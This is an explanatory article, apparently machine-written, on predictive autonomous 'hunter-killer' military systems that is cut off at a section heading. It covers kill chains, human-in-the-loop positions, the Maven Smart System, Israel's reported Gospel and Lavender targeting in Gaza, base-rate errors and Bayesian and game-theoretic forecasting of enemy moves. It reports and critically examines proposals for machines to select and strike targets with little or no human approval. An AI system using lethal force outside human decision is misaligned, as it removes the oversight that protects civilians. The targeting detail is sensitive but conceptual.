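# Autonomous hunter-killer systems that predict and act on an enemy's courses of action

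## What a predictive hunter-killer system is

A predictive hunter-killer system is a networked military system that finds targets, predicts what an enemy will do next, and attacks based on that prediction, with little or no human decision in between. The term describes a combination of capabilities, not a specific programme. No armed force has announced such a system, and no public evidence shows a complete one in service. Its parts exist, though some are more mature than others. They include software that detects vehicles in drone footage, naval guns that fire on incoming missiles without waiting for an order, drones that fly the last stretch to a target on their own, and experimental software that estimates an opponent's next move.

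The parts form a loop in which the system collects data, identifies what is where, predicts the enemy's next move, selects a response, carries out the attack, assesses the result, and starts again from the changed situation. A fast targeting system does all of this except predict, and several armed forces already own large parts of one. An early-warning service predicts but does not attack. Combining prediction with attack creates a problem that neither has alone, because a machine's estimate of something that has not yet happened becomes the basis for using force.

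The system draws on more data than any staff of analysts could read, including satellite images, drone video, radio intercepts, shipping records, and social media posts. This "big data" also includes records of past movements, from which software can learn what normal activity looks like. Artificial intelligence labels objects, combines reports from several sensors into one estimate (data fusion), and compares the resulting pattern with the plans an enemy might be following. Cyber operations can both gather information and attack. For example, an intruder in an enemy's network can read its supply orders and later shut down its radar. Robots, mostly drones, carry sensors and weapons to places where commanders would rather not send people.

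The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), written by a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon, distinguishes autonomy "at rest", meaning software that plans or advises, from autonomy "in motion", meaning robots and vehicles. It also distinguishes automated machines, which follow fixed rules with no deviation, from autonomous ones, which must "independently compose and select among different courses of action" to reach a goal. In military usage, a course of action is one of the plans open to a force. Staff officers write them for their own side and for the enemy, and a predictive system tries to predict which of the enemy's plans the enemy will follow.

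### A brigade near a border

In an invented example, an enemy brigade of about 4,000 soldiers, with tanks and artillery, is camped in a training area thirty kilometres behind a border. Its possible courses of action are to attack in the north along a good road, attack in the south after crossing a river, or withdraw to its home barracks. The defender watches with satellites, drones and radio receivers, and has gained access to the computers that handle the brigade's fuel orders.

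Suppose forty fuel trucks reach an enemy brigade one night. Identifying the trucks is easier than predicting what the brigade will do, because it needs fuel to attack in either direction or to withdraw. Bridging equipment on the southern road would be better evidence, unless the enemy commander put it there to mislead the drones. The system gives a probability for each of the three courses of action, and a person or machine then has to decide how to respond. The defender might move a reserve battalion, block the brigade's fuel orders, or send armed drones against the bridging trucks.

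If the drones strike and the brigade stays where it is, the assessment step can count the burnt trucks but cannot establish whether the strike stopped an attack or hit a unit that was about to leave. The system therefore cannot reliably learn from the result whether its forecast was right.

### Hunter-killers, kill chains and Boyd's loop

"Hunter-killer" is an old military term for dividing the work of finding and destroying a target. From 1943 the US Navy sent groups of escort carriers and destroyers into the Atlantic to look for German submarines, instead of keeping every escort beside a convoy. In Vietnam the US Army paired a low-flying scout helicopter with a gunship above it. Later, one machine did both jobs. US Air Force leaders called the MQ-9 Reaper drone a hunter-killer when they introduced it in the 2000s, to distinguish it from the Predator, which had begun as a reconnaissance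 aircraft. The Atlantic groups also acted on predictions, sinking several submarines at refuelling points that Allied codebreakers had read about in advance. People made those predictions from the enemy's written orders, during a war that was already under way.

The modern term for the whole sequence is the kill chain. US doctrine commonly divides it into six steps: find (detect something), fix (establish exactly where it is), track (follow it), target (choose a weapon and obtain approval), engage (attack) and assess (check the result). These steps don't cover the start of a predictive system's work, because they begin with detecting an object that already exists, while the system begins earlier by predicting an event that may never happen.

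Prediction fits more naturally into the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) of John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and strategist. To orient is to interpret what one has seen in the light of training, experience and expectation, and a guess about the brigade's plans belongs in this phase. The kill chain describes what one side does to a target, but both sides run Boyd's loop, and the slower one keeps facing a situation that the faster one has already changed. Husain (2021), in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, adds that each phase contains smaller loops, so a war consists of a great many loops running in parallel. Amir Husain, who founded the AI company SparkCognition, takes this as a reason to hand the work to computers. Sadler (2016), then a serving US Navy captain, drew the same conclusion in *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy*, but acknowledged that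 machines must engage targets faster and faster to stay inside an enemy's loop, which reduces direct human control.

### Where the human stands

Military writers describe human control by a person's position relative to the loop. A human *in* the loop must approve each attack. A human *on* the loop supervises and can only interrupt. A human *out of* the loop has no part in the individual attack. The American Security Project's *Hyperwar* illustrates the first position with Project Maven, the origin of today's Maven Smart System, in which software finds possible targets in drone imagery and passes them to people. It illustrates the second with the Phalanx, a radar-guided ship's gun that in automatic mode selects incoming threats and fires while a sailor can still stop it. Its example of the third is LOCUST, a US Navy experiment in which small drones fly as a swarm. This example is weaker because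 flying together is different from choosing whom to attack.

A description by Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, shows how one position slides into the next. In *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017), he spoke of networked machines exchanging data while "the human literally just watches the information flow" and steps in when a decision seems necessary. Work was describing an aid to human judgement, but an operator who mostly watches is already close to being on the loop, whatever the rules call the job. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, an article from Marine Corps University, predicts that machines will greatly change observation, orientation and action, but that the decision phase will still need a human on the loop.

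A decision-support system recommends targets or plans and leaves the formal decision to a person, whereas an autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Software that ranks the brigade's three options and proposes a strike on the southern road is decision support, even if an officer approves the proposal in ten seconds. A drone that circles over that road with instructions to hit any bridging vehicle it finds is an autonomous weapon, even though it predicts nothing. A predictive hunter-killer system connects the two, so that the weapon receives the software's recommendation as an order.

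It also has a different trigger from the automatic weapons that navies have used for years. A Phalanx predicts where a missile will be a moment later in order to hit it, but the missile is already in the air, and its path follows from speed, direction and physics. The brigade's commander can still have a change of mind at midnight. A predictive system therefore acts on an inference about intentions, hours or days ahead, rather than on an attack its sensors have measured. If it strikes first, it prevents the event that would have tested the inference. Many precautions fall between reacting to an attack and striking first. Moving a reserve battalion south, for example, is easy to reverse if the forecast is wrong, but burning the trucks is not.

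### Where the idea comes from

In the 1970s, Soviet theorists conceived a forerunner of these systems called the "reconnaissance-strike complex", which linked sensors, command posts and long-range weapons in one network. Small Wars Journal's *An Advanced Engagement Battlespace* (2017), written by the intelligence staff of the US Army's training command, reports that the Russians then saw the United States build one first. By the 2010s other states had their own versions, and American planners began looking for a new advantage.

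In *20YY*, Work and Brimley (2014) argued that guided weapons and battle networks had spread to rivals and even to non-state groups, while the cost of personnel and crewed equipment was shrinking US forces. They expected planners to turn to increasingly autonomous unmanned systems. In a later foreword, their think tank, the Center for a New American Security, described the report as the intellectual foundation of the Third Offset Strategy, which Work pursued from inside the Pentagon. An "offset" is a technological answer to an opponent's strength, as nuclear weapons were in the 1950s and precision weapons and stealth were in the 1970s.

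Prediction belongs to the first of that strategy's five building blocks. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon wanted learning systems that would analyse big data to improve "indications and warning", the intelligence term for spotting an attack in preparation, and would also help with cyber and missile defence, where people react too slowly. The other blocks were human-machine collaboration in decisions, equipment that assists the individual soldier, teams of crewed and robotic units, and networked weapons. Accounts differ on how autonomous those weapons were to be. Sadler lists them as "semi-autonomous", while Pellerin (2015), reporting a speech by Work for the Pentagon's news service, calls them "autonomous weapons". Work said in that speech that putting all five blocks on a single network would create the reconnaissance-strike complex of the 21st century. In a later essay, *Algorithmic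 Warfare And Human-Machine Collaborative Battle Networks*, he used the term "algorithmic warfare" for what the strategy's framers had expected to follow, an evolutionary step that might still have revolutionary results.

In 2017, John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Husain set out the boldest version of this idea in "On Hyperwar", published in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. They redefined the existing word "hyperwar" as a conflict in which human decision-making is almost entirely absent from the OODA loop, so the time for one cycle falls towards zero. In a book extract, they describe people giving broad inputs while machines plan, execute and adapt, making thousands of individual decisions.

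Husain has sketched how such a system might choose its actions. Military planners already calculate a "correlation of forces", a numerical comparison of two sides' strength. Husain would divide the battlefield into cells of space and time, use sensors to identify the forces in each cell, and compute the comparison cell by cell. Software would then search for the plan that inflicts the most loss on the enemy with the least movement and damage on its own side, and it could play this game against itself millions of times to improve its estimates. The scheme is a plausible way of choosing a move when positions are known, but the defender cannot learn from it what the brigade's commander intends. Husain's main evidence about combat is a 2020 contest in which an AI pilot beat a human in simulated dogfights. That contest doesn't address the problem of intent either, because it was a duel lasting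 minutes with the enemy in plain view. Husain also had a business interest in the subject, as the head of a company that worked on autonomous flight and air defence.

Even Husain said, in a 2017 interview with C4ISRNET, that the choice to begin hostilities rests with humans, and that pulling the trigger might still require a person for the foreseeable future, particularly in peacetime and in small conflicts. On this account, hyperwar is a way of fighting a war that people have already chosen. A machine that struck the brigade before it crossed the border would be making part of that choice itself.

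Chinese military thought has a parallel concept, *zhinenghua* or "intelligentised" warfare. Chinese strategists see it as the stage after mechanised warfare, which relied on engines, and "informatised" warfare, which relies on networks. In the new stage, AI shapes command as well as weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. The Congressional Research Service (2018) linked China's military work on AI to a 2017 national plan to lead the world in the technology by 2030. It judged that the military was mainly interested in faster, better-informed decisions and a range of autonomous vehicles. Those interests cover much of the loop, but aiming to decide faster falls short of a doctrine of attacking on a forecast.

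A Small Wars Journal article by US Army writers lists "Hyperactive Battlefield", "Compressed Battlefield" and "New Extended Battlefield" alongside hyperwar as labels for much the same expectation, and does not choose among them.

### Petraeus's forecast, and what exists now

TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired US Army general and former CIA director, expects armed forces in four years to have autonomous systems, the beginning of "autonomous systems of autonomous systems", and AI agents serving as staff officers. Sensors would pass data to a central command system, which would direct weapons with little or no human involvement. In *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn’t ready for it*, Petraeus and Flanagan foresee machines forming units the size of a platoon or even a battalion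 and coordinating without human intervention. They write that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose."

Petraeus still sees a role for a person. In September 2026 the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Екс-директор ЦРУ* (2026) quoted him describing an air-defence system in which a human watches everything and gives instructions, and the machine carries them out very fast. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Sees AI Agents Combining Sensors for Air Defense* (2026) reports that a month later, in New Delhi, he said the human was moving from in the loop to on the loop, and called current experiments early. The official American position is more conservative: Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, says humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot and when.

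Petraeus knows the field well, but he is not a disinterested forecaster, having joined the investment firm KKR in 2013. His examples concern air defence, where the network responds to drones and missiles already on their way. The forecast is about automation and scale, and it could come true in full even if no machine could predict whether the brigade will go north or south.

Public sources on that ability mostly describe ambitions. Pentagon officials have said they want AI to help them anticipate an opponent, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Pentagon Aims to Predict Enemy’s Actions Through AI*, and the department's AI strategy of January 2026 promotes AI agents for battle management. The hardware is much more advanced. The Center for Public Integrity notes that a handful of largely autonomous weapons have served for decades in limited defensive roles. *The Future of War*, a podcast from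 the British defence institute RUSI, reports that unmanned systems now cause nearly 90 per cent of Russian front-line casualties in Ukraine, and that Ukraine builds around eight million drones a year. Petraeus regards the need for human pilots as the constraint on going further, and told Hauschild (2026), in *Race to build drone swarms could decide Ukraine, says Petraeus*, that both sides were experimenting with ways to remove that need.

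Military organisation lags behind the technology. Petraeus praised the United States' new Autonomous Warfare Command but called for faster change (Livingstone, 2026, *US military needs ‘urgent revolutionary institutional change’ to prepare for modern war*). According to a writer in Small Wars Journal (2026), less than two per cent of investment in autonomous warfare goes to doctrine and integration. No joint framework exists for commanding autonomous formations at scale.

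| Part of the system | Stage in late 2026 | Example or source |
|---|---|---|
| Software that finds possible targets for a person to review | In service | Project Maven (American Security Project) |
| Automatic defence against incoming missiles, under supervision | In service for decades | Phalanx (Center for Public Integrity) |
| Attack drones with human pilots | In service on a mass scale | Ukraine (RUSI) |
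| Single drones that complete an attack without further human input | In trials | Petraeus, in InternetUA |
| Swarms that coordinate an attack among themselves | In trials | Ukraine and Russia (Hauschild) |
| Software that forecasts an enemy's course of action | In research and trials | Pentagon ambitions (Tom's Hardware) |
| AI agents that direct whole networks of machines | Proposed; forecast to begin by 2030 | Petraeus, in TechSpot |
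| The complete loop, attacking on a forecast | Proposed only | No announced programme |

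## Finding and identifying targets from surveillance data

A system has to locate the brigade before it can predict what the brigade will do. Software turns raw measurements into a list of targets by detecting objects, linking detections into tracks, combining sources, classifying the objects and ranking the results. Each step uses the previous step's output, so an early mistake can affect the final list.

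### From sensor to target list

Every sensor misses something. Optical satellites give sharp pictures of a brigade's camp, but only when they pass overhead and the sky is clear. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, though their images are harder to interpret. A drone can film a road for hours, but only that road. Radio receivers can detect a headquarters that camouflage hides from cameras, but they often give only a rough bearing and can't detect a unit that isn't transmitting. Phone and network records show which devices were near which masts and which numbers called each other, but someone still has to infer who was carrying each device.

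In the first step, detection, software trained on labelled images draws a box around anything resembling a vehicle and gives it a score, usually between 0 and 1. The operator chooses the minimum score for a box to count. With a low threshold, the software catches nearly every truck but also flags sheds, farm trailers and shadows. Setting it high makes the software miss trucks parked under trees, and those trucks never reach the later steps.

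A detection records a vehicle's position at one moment. To follow the vehicle, tracking software estimates its speed and direction, predicts its position in the next frame, and assigns the closest suitable detection to the same track. This works well on an empty road, but when two trucks go under a bridge together, the software may swap their identities as they come out. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* describes such a swap between a threat vehicle and a civilian one, and suggests software that would alert operators to it. Without an alert, the system attaches everything it has recorded about the threat vehicle, including the reason for attacking it, to the civilian one.

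Data fusion then combines the reports. Suppose a drone locates a bridging truck on the southern road with a typical error of 10 metres, and a radar locates it with a typical error of 30 metres. The standard method weights each report by one over its squared error, so the drone's report counts nine times as much as the radar's (1/100 against 1/900). The combined error is 1/√(1/100 + 1/900), or about 9.5 metres, which is only slightly better than the drone's alone. It is more useful that the radar keeps contact when cloud blocks the drone's camera, and that an intercepted message may reveal which unit the truck belongs to.

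The formula holds only if both reports are about the same truck. If they are about two trucks 200 metres apart, the software produces a precise position where neither truck is. The errors in the reports must also be independent. A single report that arrives twice, once directly and once through an ally's database, looks like confirmation but adds no new information.

Classification narrows a target's label from "vehicle" to "truck", then to "bridging truck", and perhaps to "bridging truck of this brigade". The software gives each label a score, which is easy to misread as a probability. A score of 0.9 means the label is right nine times in ten only if someone has tested the software on known cases that resemble the present ones. A classifier trained on desert images may give equally high scores in snow and be wrong far more often.

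Ranking orders the results by military value, how soon the target may move, and which weapons can reach it. A doubtful object can rank near the top because it would matter a lot if it were real.

A usable entry on the target list needs an identity with a confidence level, a location with a margin of error, the time of the last observation, and the sources used. For example, an entry might record a bridging truck, identified with 0.85 confidence from drone and radar data, on the southern road, located to within 10 metres and last seen at 02:10. The time matters as much as the margin of error, because a truck moving at 30 kilometres an hour travels 5 kilometres in ten minutes. The use of a building can also change, so an old entry may still have the exact coordinates but be wrong about who is inside.

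Small errors also add up. If detection, tracking, fusion and classification are each right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all four are right only 81 per cent of the time. If an officer's screen shows only the classifier's 95 per cent, that figure leaves out errors from the other three steps.

### The Maven Smart System

The US military uses the Maven Smart System for much of its work finding and identifying targets in surveillance data. The system grew out of Project Maven, which Robert Work set up in 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google, an early contractor, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. According to Just Security, the project is now under the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

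Maven now covers much more than video. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes a government-owned platform, developed by the software company Palantir, that brings together intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps for commanders and analysts. Officials say it processes about six million pages of text a day. Having these sources in one place makes them easier to fuse, but it also means that one wrong entry can appear on many screens.

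Maven has spread quickly. A five-year contract in May 2024 was meant to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference that it had about 50,000 users by January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, including the reserves. Until then, only selected units had access, through a secret network.

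Most of those people are probably not choosing targets. Terrill notes that Marines now file routine situation reports through a Maven application. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) lists logistics, readiness and budgeting among Maven's other uses, and *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems.

The public evidence on targeting comes from Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran in 2026. Officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, or about 500 a day. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at the conference Harper covered that Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These totals do not separate targets that software found from those planners had listed before the war, or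 count mistakes. The number of targets struck is a poor measure of how well they were identified, since the same campaign included the strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab.

In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the department to make Maven a programme of record (an established acquisition programme) by the end of September. The main technical shortage is computing power. Mazol said the department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres, and the department has asked Congress to fund government-owned ones.

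### Recognising a tank and inferring a combatant

Software can recognize a tank as a target by its appearance. A tank has a known shape and heat pattern, and civilians don't drive them. If the software confuses a tank with a bulldozer, a second picture from another angle will usually show which it is, and the picture can be added to the training data with the correct label.

A fighter in ordinary clothes looks like a civilian. Face recognition can help match a person on the street to a person in a file, but it cannot determine that person's status under the laws of war, a distinction Altiorem draws in its summary of a legal report on Gaza. That status depends on what the person does or whether they belong to an armed group, and software has to infer both from traces in surveillance data.

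Much of the inference relies on pattern-of-life analysis, which records movements and contacts over days or weeks to establish a routine. This is fairly reliable for detecting changes in a brigade's activity. If forty fuel trucks arrive one night instead of the usual ten, something has changed, whatever the explanation. Identifying a person as a militant requires a stronger inference. A man who often visits a militant's house and calls the same numbers may be another militant, but he may also be the militant's brother, doctor or generator repairman. More data of the same kind can add detail about the relationship without showing which of these he is.

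Mistakes about people are also harder to discover than mistakes about vehicles. Investigators can identify a burnt vehicle from its wreckage, but people may dispute for years whether a dead man was a combatant. If the attacker's records list him as one, developers may train the next version of the software on the error.

### Why most of those flagged can be civilians

Even a good classifier does badly when the thing it looks for is rare. The reason is the base rate, meaning how common something is before any test. Take a population of 1,000,000 people of whom 1 per cent, or 10,000, are combatants. A classifier catches 90 per cent of the combatants and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 9,000 combatants. It also flags 1 per cent of 990,000 civilians, which is 9,900 people. Of the 18,900 people on the list, fewer than half are combatants:

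9,000 / (9,000 + 9,900) ≈ 48 per cent.

The classifier is working as designed, but because civilians outnumber combatants 99 to 1, its small error rate among civilians produces more names than its high success rate among combatants. If the same classifier were used where nine in ten people are combatants, such as the brigade's camp, about 99.9 per cent of those it flagged would be combatants. A test result from a military training area is therefore a poor guide to how the software will perform in a city.

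A second source can help a great deal if it is independent, meaning that it is no more likely to flag a civilian whom the first wrongly flagged than any other civilian. Suppose it has the same error rates, and the system keeps only people whom both sources flag. The system keeps 90 per cent of the 9,000 combatants and 1 per cent of the 9,900 civilians, which leaves 8,100 combatants and 99 civilians. But it now misses 1,900 of the original 10,000 combatants instead of 1,000.

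Real sources are seldom so independent. If both rely on the same phone records, a doctor who calls militants will look suspicious in both. If the second source repeats half of the first one's false alarms and still confirms 90 per cent of the combatants, 4,950 civilians remain on the list.

| Stage | Combatants | Civilians | Combatants as a share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole population | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1% |
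| Flagged by the first source | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| Also flagged by an independent second source | 8,100 | 99 | 99% |
| Also flagged by a correlated second source | 8,100 | 4,950 | 62% |

In both of the last two cases, an officer may see two green ticks beside a name. How much weight the ticks deserve depends on where the data came from, so the entry on the target list has to include its sources.

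### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza is the best-known case of an army reportedly using software to score people as well as things. The Gospel system produces lists of structures. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) says these include buildings, bridges, tunnels and power installations. Human Rights Watch (2024), relying on media reports, adds the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", civilian structures that the army attacks to shock people into turning against Hamas. A family home is listed because someone who lives there is suspected of being a militant, so if that suspicion is wrong, the home is wrongly listed too.

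The Israeli military says the Gospel helps it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Ben Daniel's *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) reports that the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the campaign, more than twice the total for the whole 51-day war of 2014. Ben Daniel, who regards the campaign as genocide, argues that precision in a single strike does not amount to restraint, because it can become a reason to strike more often. Greater precision can indeed coincide with more errors, since an army that halves its error rate but triples its targets makes one and a half times as many errors.

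According to one study, Lavender gives every person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to a militant group or be close to one (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026, *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“*). The inputs include phone locations, messages, payments, drone and street-camera footage, and family ties. Officers set a threshold, and everyone above it becomes a potential target. Lavender is a decision-support system because it is used to plan attacks that people or other systems carry out.

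Rehak describes Lavender's method as positive-unlabelled learning. The software starts with a small group of known militants and a large unlabelled population. It identifies characteristics that the known militants share, then scores everyone else by their similarity to that group. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, instead describes Lavender as supervised learning, which uses labelled training data. The difference matters for estimating errors, because without a reliable set of confirmed civilians, developers cannot directly measure how often the software flags a civilian.

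The results also depend on the group of people the software starts from. Rehak describes them as confirmed militants, while Human Rights Watch describes them as people whom the military suspects of an affiliation. If that suspicion is too broad, the software will reproduce it across the population. Nobody outside the military knows exactly which features raise a score, but Human Rights Watch found some clues in a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then head of the Israeli signals intelligence unit 8200, which describes a very similar "target machine". The clues include sharing a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing one's phone or address. In peacetime, changes of address might help identify a few people who are hiding, but they became nearly useless for this after Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza on 13 October 2023.

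Six intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting told the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, that the army relied on the system almost completely in the first weeks of the war, and that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Abraham reports that the army knew Lavender made what officers regarded as errors in about 10 per cent of cases, some involving people with no connection to a militant group. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. At that rate, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

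In the worked example, that check is a very weak second source. It passes nearly every combatant and, if half the civilians on the list are men, half of the civilians. It would raise the share of combatants on the list from 48 to about 65 per cent.

According to Ynetnews, the army approved Lavender for wide use after intelligence staff checked a random sample of its predictions and found that 90 per cent were right. This most naturally means that nine in ten of the people flagged were militants, so the figure corresponds to the last column of the table and already takes the base rate into account. A list of 37,000 would still include about 3,700 people marked wrongly. In a population of some 2.2 million, that would be only about one non-militant in 600, much better than the 1 per cent in the example. Such accuracy is possible, but the public accounts do not establish how the staff confirmed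 the sample. If they used the same surveillance files that had produced the scores, their check was not independent. A sample taken at one threshold is also a poor guide to accuracy at another, because lowering the threshold adds people who resemble the known militants less.

The Israeli military rejects much of this account. In The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denies using any AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether a person is one. It calls Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and says the database is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. According to the statement, analysts must examine each target independently, and commanders assess the expected civilian harm for each strike.

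That denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of AI, who described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the military had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. Calling the system a database also doesn't rule out scoring, because a database can store scores. The more important disagreement is over whether analysts made independent checks. On this point, the directives in the military's statement conflict with the practice that Abraham's sources described. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully test such reports without access to the systems. The officers had direct knowledge, but they are few and anonymous, and the 20-second figure comes from one person describing a particular period.

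Once a person has been identified, the military still has to locate them. The officers told Abraham that another tool, "Where's Daddy?", tracked marked people and alerted the army when they entered their family homes, and that the army then bombed them there. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, and warned that a phone's location is too inexact for this purpose and that people in a war zone often change or lose their phones. It also found data that the military had apparently put online by mistake, which seemed to belong to the military's system for estimating how many civilians remained in each area. The population figures in that data matched a ten-year-old census.

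*‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), a documentary presented in September 2026, draws on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. Abraham and Szor report that in many cases the person the army meant to kill turned out not to have been in the house.

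## How a machine predicts an enemy's next move

Once the system has found the brigade, it has to predict what the brigade's commander will decide. Most software that does this automates part of a procedure that intelligence officers carry out by hand.

### The staff method

American officers call the procedure intelligence preparation of the battlefield. The U.S. Marine Corps manual *MCRP 2-10B.1* lists four steps: define the operational environment, describe its effects on operations, evaluate the enemy, and determine the enemy's courses of action. In the border example, the staff would first decide which stretch of border to study and for how many days. They would then mark the roads that can carry tanks and the places where engineers could bridge the river. Next, they would describe how this enemy normally fights, such as how far behind the tanks it keeps its artillery. Finally, they would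 write down what the brigade might do.

*JP 2-01.3*, an older manual for all the US services, splits the last step into smaller tasks, including identifying the enemy's likely objectives, listing the full set of courses of action, ranking them, and working each one out in detail. Listing the full set is hard, and careful ranking can't make up for a missing option. For example, if the brigade is on a routine exercise and will stay in camp, a list containing only attack in the north, attack in the south and withdrawal doesn't include the right answer.

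Staffs pay special attention to the most likely course of action on the list, which is the one they expect the enemy to choose, and the most dangerous, which is the one that would do their own side the most harm. If the northern road leads to a city and the southern one leads to farmland, the northern attack is the most dangerous course even if it is not the most likely. Kott and Ownby (2015) explain in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* that culture, doctrine and psychology can lead a commander away from the move that would work best in theory. Software that computes the enemy's best move can therefore give a different forecast from software that learns the enemy's habits.

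Officers also list indicators, which are events they would expect under one plan but not the others, and decide where to look for them. Bridging equipment on the southern road is one example. The rest of the defender's planning depends on this work. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) warn that a wrong forecast of the enemy's course of action carries over into the plan for moving one's own troops.

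### Bayesian plan recognition

Plan recognition means inferring an actor's plan from the actions observed so far. The Bayesian version needs a list of possible plans, a starting probability for each (the prior), and the chance of seeing a particular event under each plan (the likelihood). When a report arrives, the software multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. The output is an updated probability for each plan, called the posterior:

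P(plan | report) = P(report | plan) × P(plan) / the sum of that product over all plans.

Suppose the staff starts with probabilities of 0.5 for the northern attack, 0.3 for the southern attack and 0.2 for withdrawal. A drone then films bridging equipment moving south. The staff judges that the probability of this movement would be 0.6 if the brigade meant to attack in the south, 0.1 if it meant to attack in the north, and 0.3 if it meant to withdraw, because some of the engineers' home barracks are along the southern road.

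| Course of action | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack in the north | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Attack in the south | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Withdraw | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The southern attack is now three times as likely as either alternative, but on these figures there is still a nearly 40% chance that the brigade does something else. The likelihood of 0.6 and the posterior of 0.62 are close only by coincidence. The likelihood is the chance of seeing the equipment if the attack is coming, while the posterior is the chance that the attack is coming, given that the equipment has been seen.

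The forty fuel trucks would be about equally likely under all three plans, so seeing them changes nothing. If artillery ammunition also goes forward, with a likelihood of 0.8 under each attack plan and 0.1 under withdrawal, the posterior probabilities become 0.21 for the northern attack, 0.76 for the southern attack and 0.03 for withdrawal. The ammunition report nearly rules out withdrawal but leaves the odds between north and south unchanged. If the software mistakenly counts the bridging report twice, the probability of a southern attack rises from 62 to 82 per cent.

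The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are hard to get. A staff can estimate from exercises how often this enemy moves its bridges before a river crossing. It has far fewer cases, perhaps none, of this enemy attacking across this border, so the prior is largely a judgement. One doubtful figure can also change the result. If the staff thinks the enemy might well send bridges south as a diversion, and raises the likelihood of that move under a northern attack from 0.1 to 0.4, the posteriors become 0.45, 0.41 and 0.14, and the north is again the most likely course.

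### Game-theoretic search

An enemy commander who knows that drones watch the southern road can choose what they film, based on what he or she expects the defender to conclude. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, models this directly. Its inputs are the moves open to each side and a score for every combination of moves. The software looks for a pair of strategies, one for each side, where neither side would gain by changing only its own. It then predicts a single move for each side, or a mixture of moves with a probability for each.

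Suppose the brigade has decided to attack, and the defender has one reserve battalion to place. The table gives the attack's chance of success.

| | Brigade attacks in the north | Brigade attacks in the south |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reserve in the north | 30% | 60% |
| Reserve in the south | 90% | 20% |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the reserve always stood in the north, the brigade would attack in the south. The defender would then do better to move the reserve south, which would make the northern attack attractive, and so on. To leave the defender with nothing to exploit, the brigade must attack in the north with a probability *p* that makes both positions of the reserve equally good:

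30*p* + 60(1 − *p*) = 90*p* + 20(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.4.

The same calculation for the defender puts the reserve in the north with probability 0.7, and the attack then succeeds 48 per cent of the time. The attack is more likely to come in the south, but the reserve should usually stand in the north because an attack there nearly always succeeds if it meets no reserve. The calculation thus weighs the enemy's most likely course of action against the most dangerous one.

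This is a reliable guide to placing the reserve, because if the table is right, the 70–30 mixture holds the attack to 48 per cent whatever the brigade's commander does. It is less reliable as a forecast. The commander will attack in the north 40 per cent of the time only if they see the same table and reason the same way, and a commander who overrates the river as an obstacle would be working from a different table.

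Real battles have far too many possible moves for a complete table, so programmers use shortcuts. CADET, a planning tool for US Army brigades, used fixed rules for action, reaction and counteraction. For example, when one friendly unit had to pass through another's lines, a rule checked for enemy artillery within range, added its fire as the enemy's reaction, and prompted a response. Nine officers graded CADET's plans and human ones without knowing which was which, and the averages were nearly equal, at 4.2 and 4.4 out of ten. CADET did not look ahead at all, yet its plans seemed to the judges to anticipate the enemy several moves ahead, an impression Kott and Ownby call "largely an illusion". Experts' approval of a plan is therefore poor evidence that the software can predict an enemy's moves.

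### Learning from the past and from simulated battles

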